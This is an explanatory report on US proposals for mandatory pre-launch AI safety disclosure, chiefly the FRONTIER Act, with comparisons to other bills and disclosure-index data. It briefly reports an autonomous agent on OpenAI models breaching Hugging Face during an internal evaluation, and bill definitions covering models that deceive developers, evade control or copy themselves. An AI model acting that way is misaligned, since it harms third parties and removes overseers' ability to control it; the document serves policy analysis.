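# Requiring AI safety disclosure in the United States: acts of Congress and federal contract conditions

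## What pre-launch safety disclosure is, and what federal law requires now

Pre-launch safety disclosure means giving people outside an AI company information about a new model on or before the day the company releases it. The information covers the dangerous things the model can do, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. The debate in the United States concerns a handful of frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time (frontier models). These companies usually publish a system card (sometimes called a model card) alongside a new model, which describes its tests, risks and safeguards. As of early December 2026, no federal statute appears to require them to publish one.

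"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so bills set numerical thresholds, usually for the computing power used in training or its cost, and often add a revenue test to spare smaller firms. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, combines a cost threshold with a revenue test. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would miss a new model, which has earned nothing on launch day. That matters little for a bill about shutting systems down, but a pre-launch disclosure duty would need a different test, such as the whole company's revenue.

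### What a developer discloses, to whom and when

The benefits and risks of disclosure depend on who receives the information. A published report reaches researchers and customers, but also competitors and people who hope to misuse the model. A confidential report to a government agency can include more detail, but its usefulness depends on the agency's ability to evaluate it. A licensed private auditor can examine the raw evidence inside the company, but may report little more than a conclusion. Proposals often combine these approaches. Anthropic has pitched lawmakers a draft bill that would require developers to test their models and be open about the findings. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess both the company and its models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators who found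 an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Disclosures also vary in content. Test results describe what a particular model did, such as how much it could help someone plan a cyberattack. A risk plan, or frontier AI framework, sets out how the developer will assess catastrophic risks and what it will do about them, and a company can write one before the model exists. An account of safeguards describes the measures meant to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Incident reports cover models already in use, so they come too late for those models' launches but are relevant to the next one.

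Before training a model, a developer can disclose only its plans. Once the model can be tested, a law can require test results before the company's own staff start using it or before its public release. A law can also require new results after a substantial change, because a report on the original model may not accurately describe a version with further training or new tools.

The case for an early deadline got stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The breach began in an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a disclosure duty that took effect only at public release would have come too late. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents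 outside structured testing. It would therefore probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would apply earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment.

### Disclosure and licensing

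A duty to disclose does not by itself let the government stop a launch, so officials who find a report alarming need some other legal power to act. Under a pure disclosure law, the developer submits its report and releases the model, and it breaks the law if it fails to report or reports falsely. Under a licensing law, the developer cannot release the model until the government approves it. A halting power falls between the two, since the developer may release the model unless an official or a judge intervenes.

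Proposals before Congress now include all of these in various combinations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which makes it a licensing bill. The SAFE AI Act would set government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The revised FRONTIER Act, whose original version is H.R. 9925, has no binding federal safety standards, but Hashim and colleagues say that, like the other two, it would let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's draft would restrict this power more tightly by requiring the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend a model and barring any other agency from suspending one. A bill described as one that "requires transparency" may therefore do other things as well.

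Disclosure has consequences even if the requirement gives no one the power to halt a launch. A published test result can deter customers, give a plaintiff evidence of what the company knew, or help an agency decide where to use its existing powers.

### Statutes, rules, orders and contracts

The federal government could create a disclosure duty by several routes, and they bind different people:

- A statute is a law that Congress enacts, and it binds every company that fits its terms, whether or not the company does business with the government.
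- An agency rule fills in the details of a statute and binds the companies the statute covers, but only as far as Congress gave the agency authority.
- An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, which binds federal agencies and reaches private companies only where the president already has legal power over them.
- A contract clause binds the company that signs the contract, and sometimes that company's suppliers, so a developer that dislikes the terms can decline the sale.

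These routes often work together. H.R. 9917 would direct the Department of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. The statute would create the duty, and the rules would supply much of the detail. The routes also differ in how long their results last. Undoing a statute takes another act of Congress, but a president can rescind an executive order. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

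### The federal position in December 2026

CNA reported that Congress had passed no general AI law by mid-October and was then out of session until after the midterm elections. In late November, Tam's *United States*, an overview for businesses from the law firm Baker McKenzie, still described the federal proposals as not yet law. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues listed the MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER bills as proposals. The sources reviewed here give no sign that any such law was enacted between October and early December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party as eager to act on AI but undecided about how. Bills that the present Congress does not finish will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

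Older statutes, of which the Defense Production Act of 1950 is the best known, give the executive branch some power to demand information from companies. An official must choose to use that power, so it is not a standing rule that every frontier developer must report before every launch.

The Trump administration's AI safety arrangements are formally voluntary. An executive order set up a 30-day window in which developers could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but it gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls and outside auditors. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the signatories had agreed to hire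 an external auditor by the end of the month, a deadline reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

In practice, the government has been more forceful than the paper suggests. CNA reported that in June Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A month later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. If these accounts are right, the United States has had something close to informal licensing with no statutory duty to disclose, roughly the opposite of what most transparency advocates have asked for.

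The existing binding duties come from the states. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

### What developers publish, and what they leave out

The most systematic check on company disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scoring of companies by researchers at Stanford and other universities. ("Foundation model" is broader than "frontier model" and includes smaller general-purpose systems.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. The researchers contacted 23 companies.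 Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on another six from public documents, with an AI agent as a second searcher. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then submit corrections, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these firms want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to seek a very good one.

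The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the drop does not reflect companies' behaviour alone. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and deliberately made several harder to satisfy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives firmer evidence of declining cooperation: 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

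For pre-launch safety the overall score matters less than a dozen or so of the indicators. These are the numbers of companies, out of 13, that met them in the scoring by Wan and colleagues:

| What the company disclosed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it added in the later stages of training | 8 |
| Its measures against theft of the model | 8 |
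| The level at which it treats a risk as unacceptable | 7 |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of pre-release risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlap with its test questions | 0 |

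Most of the companies listed the risks they had considered, but far fewer disclosed what they found when they tested for them. The last line matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well just because it has seen them before, and no company disclosed enough to rule that out.

A system card can cover one topic in detail and say almost nothing about another. Meta's card for Llama 4 estimates the greenhouse gas emissions from training at 1,999 tons, yet Meta met only one of the five indicators on risk and none of the five on safeguards built into the model. Anthropic and OpenAI each met three of the risk indicators and four of the safeguard indicators, but neither met any of the nine on computing resources.

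That last gap is a problem for any definition of frontier models based on the cost or scale of training. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed what their models cost. The figures were about $10 million and $7–8 million, a tenth or less of the threshold in H.R. 9917. Outsiders have to estimate the cost of the models most likely to exceed such a threshold, so a law that used one would need developers to tell the government that they are covered.

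The index is limited evidence of what companies disclose today. Its scores cover flagship models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have overtaken, and California's law took effect only after the scoring. Large developers may well publish more now, and some of what they publish is no longer voluntary. The index also measures only whether a company has made a statement, so a false statement could earn the same point as a true one.

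### The arguments over compulsion

This last limit is close to the main argument for making disclosure compulsory, which is that outsiders cannot check what a developer claims about its own model. Developers also have an incentive to publish more about capabilities than about risks, and they do. Good capability results help sell a product, whereas Wan and colleagues note that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, argues in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* contrasts AI with car safety, where a federal agency crashes the cars itself and publishes the data.

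The argument is good, but it supports more than disclosure. Even when the law requires a system card, it is still the company's own account. A legal requirement adds a common minimum and a penalty for lying, but the penalty deters only if somebody can find the lie. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has reason to want auditors or government testers to have access to the model too, and the bills now before Congress have moved in that direction.

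Opponents cite the cost of disclosure and the risk of leaks. The index provides a little evidence on cost. Companies had four weeks to answer 100 questions, with up to two more weeks on request. Seven did so, while one that declined said its team was too busy. Large developers can evidently handle the paperwork. The index does not show what the testing and auditing that a mandate might require would cost. That expense would weigh more on smaller firms, which is the reason for revenue thresholds.

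The more serious worry is that disclosure could leak sensitive information. A full account of how a model helped with a dangerous task could teach others to do it, and a precise description of safeguards could help someone get around them. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect, including how they use their computing power, and Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about training data. But the worry can be exaggerated. Anthropic and Google both cited security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both disclosed enough about their protections against model theft to earn the point for it. The risk depends largely on how much detail a law requires.

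Confidential reporting deals with most of what remains, since dangerous details can go to an agency or an auditor and stay out of the published card. The public must then trust the recipient, and the recent federal record gives some reason for doubt. The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it as of September 10, according to CBS News. Also in August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular systems.

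## The FRONTIER Act: how a federal disclosure mandate would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would combine public reports, confidential filings and private audits, each of which has weaknesses. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the 74-page bill in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules, receive the confidential reports and license the auditors of the largest companies.

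### Which developers the bill covers

The bill covers frontier developers, which are organizations that have trained a frontier model or started to. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. Two higher tiers depend on money, and developers in those tiers must also meet all the requirements of the tiers below.

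| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Launch reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, annual compliance audit, registration, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

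A developer must meet both financial tests to enter a tier. The figures are totals for the preceding 36 months and include affiliated companies. Because the bill counts the company's revenue rather than the model's, it avoids the launch-day gap in H.R. 9917. But a laboratory with billions in investment and almost no revenue would stay in the bottom tier however much it spent on training.

It is unclear whether the bill covers companies that adapt other developers' models. Read literally, it might treat a start-up that downloads a frontier model and trains it a little further as having trained a frontier model itself, because the computing total includes the original training run. The sponsors do not seem to intend this. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Florida cosponsor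 Scott Franklin said the bill was aimed at the handful of companies building the most powerful models, not at start-ups.

The Under Secretary could raise any of the thresholds by rule but could not lower them. This is a weakness because developers need less computing to reach the same capability as training methods improve. A model as dangerous as today's frontier models may eventually take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and only Congress could then bring such a model under the law.

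Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things in that incident:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
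- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out harm that accumulates over many small incidents, and it expressly leaves out lawful activity by the federal government.

### What developers would have to publish

A large developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework within a year of enactment or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. It would also have to comply with the framework, which would make a currently voluntary promise enforceable. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether a model is too risky to release or use internally, how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The company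 would choose its own risk thresholds. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the mandate's effect would depend heavily on how strict those requirements are.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new or substantially modified model. Some of the report's required contents are routine, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The valuable part is the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment made under the developer's framework, and the extent to which outsiders took part. Most companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index did not publish such results at release, so the requirement would change what they do.

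The FRONTIER Act would change less than the sponsors' description suggests. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists capabilities among the subjects of transparency reports, but the bill's own list does not. A developer would have to disclose a capability only if it figured in an assessment of catastrophic risk. The smallest frontier developers might disclose no safety results, because the required results come from assessments under a framework, which only large developers must have. The bill also gives no start date for transparency reports, so the duty would presumably apply from enactment, up to a year before the first frameworks were due.

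Two definitions determine when a report is due. Deployment means making a model available to third parties, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company's own staff could therefore use a model for months without triggering a report. A substantial modification is a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Further training that makes a model more capable does not obviously fit that definition, although the result might count as a new model. The Under Secretary would have to resolve this by rule.

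If a deployment is confidential for security reasons, the developer may delay publishing the report as long as the Under Secretary receives it by the time of deployment. The bill forbids knowingly false statements in transparency reports but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Every year a large developer must also hire an outside auditor to check whether it has followed its framework. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The bill sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit, so a slow audit could delay publication for a long time.

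A large developer must file a registration statement listing its identity, offices, main owners and contact points, renew it annually and pay a fee. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This requirement resembles a license, except that the Under Secretary cannot refuse a complete filing on safety grounds.

Developers may redact transparency reports, frameworks and compliance audits to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their "risk-prevention mechanisms," or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted material for five years and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. That is a sensible answer to the leak problem, but the bill sets no deadline for sending the copy. The limits are tighter for IVO reports, which developers may redact only as far as reasonably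 necessary. Officials can also ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction in an IVO report that looks too broad. Launch reports, which matter most for pre-launch disclosure, have no such review procedure.

### Incidents and internal use

Some information would go to the government in confidence. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. These incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports sent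 to the Under Secretary.

Every three months, large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. This would partly make up for the lack of a transparency report before internal use.

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana cosponsor, apparently had the July breach of Hugging Face in mind when she said in the release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors." The bill probably would have required OpenAI to report the breach, assuming the model was above the computing threshold. The requirement covers loss of control wherever it happens, and the exception for evaluations applies only to deceptive behavior that a test was designed to elicit. But the report would have gone to the government in confidence, and the public would not have seen it. Congress and the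 president would have received only anonymized, aggregated information about such incidents, in annual reports starting by January 2028.

### Licensed auditors for the largest developers

The annual compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own plan, so a company with a bad plan could pass. For very large developers, the bill therefore adds an IVO, which judges whether the plan and the precautions are good enough.

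An applicant for an IVO license must submit its testing methods, its procedure for prescribing corrections, its plan for keeping up with the technology and its staff's qualifications. Before granting the license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. A very large developer must hire an IVO within a year after the first IVO with capacity for a client is licensed, or within 90 days of entering the top tier, whichever is later. The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but not for the first license, so if no organization qualified, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin.

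The IVO gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and must report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. It must judge whether the developer's precautions are sufficient for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. Under this cost-benefit test, a model with large expected benefits could pass despite considerable risk, and two competent IVOs might disagree about the same model because estimates of both benefits and risks are very uncertain.

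When an IVO recommends corrections, the developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about them, but the bill does not directly require it to make them. The IVO then gives an opinion on whether the developer's response is enough. That opinion goes to the Under Secretary, who could also write rules that make corrections mandatory in some circumstances.

An IVO's main reason not to approve models too easily is that it could lose its license, and therefore its business. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models that the IVO verified turn out not to have acceptable precautions, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix. The threat of lawsuits adds little, because the bill makes the IVO immune from suits over catastrophic harm except where willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

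### Enforcement and emergency orders

The Under Secretary would receive most of the evidence but could not sue. The US attorney general could bring cases, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports, although a federal case would take priority over a state case about the same violation. Courts could order compliance and impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. A company at the top tier's revenue minimum takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be about 22% of its daily revenue. For a company ten times larger, it would be about 2%. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, which is negligible for a large developer.

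The bill also gives the Commerce Secretary power to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order can therefore come before launch. The procedure has two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must justify the order with adequate evidence.
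2. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with written findings, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

No court may review a provisional order before the final order is issued, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., reviews final orders and may set one aside if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Appeals go to the D.C. Circuit. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can carry up to 10 years in prison.

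This procedure would also limit the government. No federal official, including the president, could use any other procedure to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to stop an attempt. If the act had been in force in June, when the administration reportedly forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, officials relying on that ground would have needed a formal order with a stated basis and an expiry date. Officials could easily avoid this limit if they could honestly give a different reason for restricting a model.

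### A launch with dates

Suppose Congress enacts the bill unchanged on March 1, 2027, and the first IVO with room for a client gets its license on October 1 of that year. Calder AI, a fictional company above the top thresholds, hires the IVO by October 1, 2028. It launches a model on February 1, 2029, and on April 2 it starts letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). The bill lists a new fine-tuning capability as an example of a substantial modification if the capability calls for a new risk assessment. Calder receives an IVO report on March 1 and a compliance audit on June 1.

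| Latest date | Document | Recipient | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2028 | Frontier AI framework | Public | One year after enactment |
| March 1, 2028 | Registration statement | Under Secretary | One year after enactment, then annually |
| Every three months | Summary of risks from internal use | Under Secretary | Quarterly, unless both agree on another schedule |
| February 1, 2029 | Transparency report on the new model | Public | Before or when deploying: **launch day is allowed** |
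| March 1 | IVO assessment report | Calder and Under Secretary | At least every six months |
| March 15 | Calder's response to recommended corrections | IVO | 14 days after Calder receives the assessment |
| March 22 | Opinion on that response | Calder | 7 days after the IVO receives the response |
| March 31 | Post-assessment report, including the opinion | Under Secretary | 30 days after Calder receives the assessment |
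| March 31 | Summary and redacted copy of the IVO report | Public; redacted copy also to the Under Secretary, the attorney general and opted-in states | 30 days after Calder receives the assessment |
| April 2 | Transparency report on the fine-tuning feature | Public | Before or when deploying: **launch day is allowed** |
| July 1 | Summary and redacted copy of the compliance audit | Public; redacted copy also to the same officials | 30 days after Calder receives the audit |

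On this calendar, the IVO's report arrives a month after the launch. The bill does not prevent an earlier report, and the IVO could examine the model throughout its development, but no assessment has to be complete before release. The bill also sets no period for the Under Secretary to read a transparency report before customers get the model.

The modification follows the same pattern. If the IVO decides on April 9 that fine-tuning has invalidated its earlier findings, it has until April 16 to submit a supplemental report. Calder must respond to the IVO by April 23, the IVO gives its opinion by April 30, and Calder's formal response reaches the Under Secretary by May 7, five weeks after the feature opened. If Calder had also loosened its framework on March 20 to permit the feature, its published justification would not be due until April 19.

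### Changes from the June draft, and the critics

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. Under that draft, every large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in revenue, would have needed an IVO, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. The introduced bill lowers the revenue threshold to $50 million, adds the spending tests and requires IVOs only for the top tier. More companies may therefore need a framework and an audit, but fewer would be judged on whether their precautions are adequate.

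The deadline for most incident reports fell from 15 days to 72 hours. The emergency orders are new. Licensing of IVOs moved from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, to the new Under Secretary. The clause displacing state laws now covers a narrower range of subjects but no longer expires after three years.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft had drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cited a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The revision won some people over. In a later release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy praised it for closing gaps and tightening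 deadlines.

However, the introduced bill contains no whistleblower protection. The draft would have protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law, with reinstatement and double back pay for employees who suffered retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made the omission one of its main objections in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. An online essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that the omission is odd because the bill gives the public a confidential channel for reporting incidents. An employee could use that channel and then be fired for it.

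Obernolte has a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460), but Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that it had not had a committee markup since its referral in May 2025. The lack of whistleblower protections in the FRONTIER Act is especially important because employees are among the few people who could know that a transparency report is false. The reports rest largely on the company's own tests, and outside the top tier the annual auditor checks only compliance with the framework.

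Critics who want earlier intervention also have a good case, especially for models whose weights the developer releases. A company could publish its transparency report and the weights on the same day. Even an immediate emergency order would then come too late, because it binds the developer and people acting with it, but not others who have already downloaded the weights. If the company had to send the report to the Under Secretary two weeks before launch, officials would at least have time to read it. This would cause some delay and might put pressure on officials to treat the two weeks as an approval process.

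The Secretary may be able to use the emergency power earlier than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is not close. A cautious Secretary might still wait for clear danger, and a court might read "imminent" in its ordinary sense. Safety groups have reason to want clearer wording, and so do developers, who could lose up to 45 days of sales before any ordinary court review.

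Industry's public objections have mostly concerned national consistency and calibration to risk. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued for a consistent national approach at a December 1 panel covered by Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He had warned in March, commenting on a White House framework, that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The sponsors answer with tiers that put the heaviest duties on the companies that spend the most.

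*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, has said disclosure and outside auditing already have support from both large developers and safety advocates. If he is right, the bill's effect on state laws is harder to agree on than its disclosure duties. When the bill was introduced, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia called the compromise imperfect but defended it as a step that could pass this Congress.

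### Status in early December 2026

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has not passed. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. There is no sign that the hearing took place, and Broadband Breakfast's two articles on the bill in the last week of November don't mention one.

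Meanwhile, on November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill, with full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The main reported change is that state laws more protective than the federal act would remain in force. The text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast, and it is not clear whether Obernolte supports the new version. The thresholds and deadlines in the July bill may therefore change before a vote. The present Congress ends on January 3, and in the next one the bill will have competition from a fellow Democrat. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

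## Other proposals in Congress: government review, FTC rules and incident reports

The FRONTIER Act would allow a company to launch a model on the day it publishes its safety report. Some rival proposals would give a federal agency access to the model weeks before launch. Others would place lighter requirements on developers, such as publishing a fact sheet or filing a report after something goes wrong.

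### Government review before release

The American AI Security Act would send new AI models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence and code-breaking agency, for review before release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules for covered models in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before first releasing a covered model, or releasing a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

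Each review would last 30 days. The government could extend it once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. In general, the developer could then deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

That default stops an agency from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it also makes the bill's protection depend on NSA staffing. An overloaded team would have to let models through unexamined or make hasty recommendations. Frequent updates would add to the load, since each substantial modification needs its own review. MeriTalk's account mentions no public report, so customers and researchers might learn nothing from the process.

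The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program, and companies that failed to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says every developer above a computing threshold would have to take part. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, as in the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

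Hawley and Blumenthal also want the program to inform later legislation. One stated purpose of their bill, which the legislative database AGORA reproduces as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give Congress empirical data for federal oversight. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. Under the version on Congress.wiki, that plan must summarize test findings on models' potential as weapons, their ability to copy themselves and their tendency to scheme (to deceive the people overseeing them). MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favorable analysis from a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, notes that the bill includes nationalization as a possible way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

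A company that refused to take part could not deploy its model, but the bill sets no standard that the model must meet. A model with alarming results could still go on sale, and Congress would have to decide afterwards what to do about it. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, the licensing bill, would leave that decision to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

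### Public reports enforced by the Federal Trade Commission

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, run a public disclosure system. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill on March 26, 2026, with Lawler and Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The FTC would have a year from enactment to write the rules, which would apply 90 days later, so the first disclosures might come about 15 months after enactment.

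The bill covers companies that provide a foundation model or services based on one, if the model meets any one of four tests:

- it performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, civil rights or certain other interests;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users;
- it has more than 10 million monthly downloads;
- its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

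These tests are broader than the FRONTIER Act's. A popular chatbot would qualify even if its training used little computing power, and so could a small model with a dangerous specialty. The FTC could also lower the numerical thresholds as training methods improve. A July bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, likewise defines a frontier model by its performance at dangerous tasks (U.S. Senate, 2026). Under a capability test, a company may not know the law applies until it has tested the model, which gives it a reason to test less thoroughly. The three numerical tests in H.R. 8094 limit that problem for the best-known models.

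Developers would have to disclose information about a model before deploying it commercially and keep that information up to date. The disclosures would include summaries of the training data, the model's intended uses and foreseen risks, the company's procedures for monitoring incidents, and the computing power used to train and run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI met none of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index's indicators on computing resources, so the computing requirement alone would change what they publish. Developers would also have to disclose performance results on public or industry-standard benchmarks and the model's precautions for 12 kinds of sensitive question, including those about nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, mortgages and hiring.

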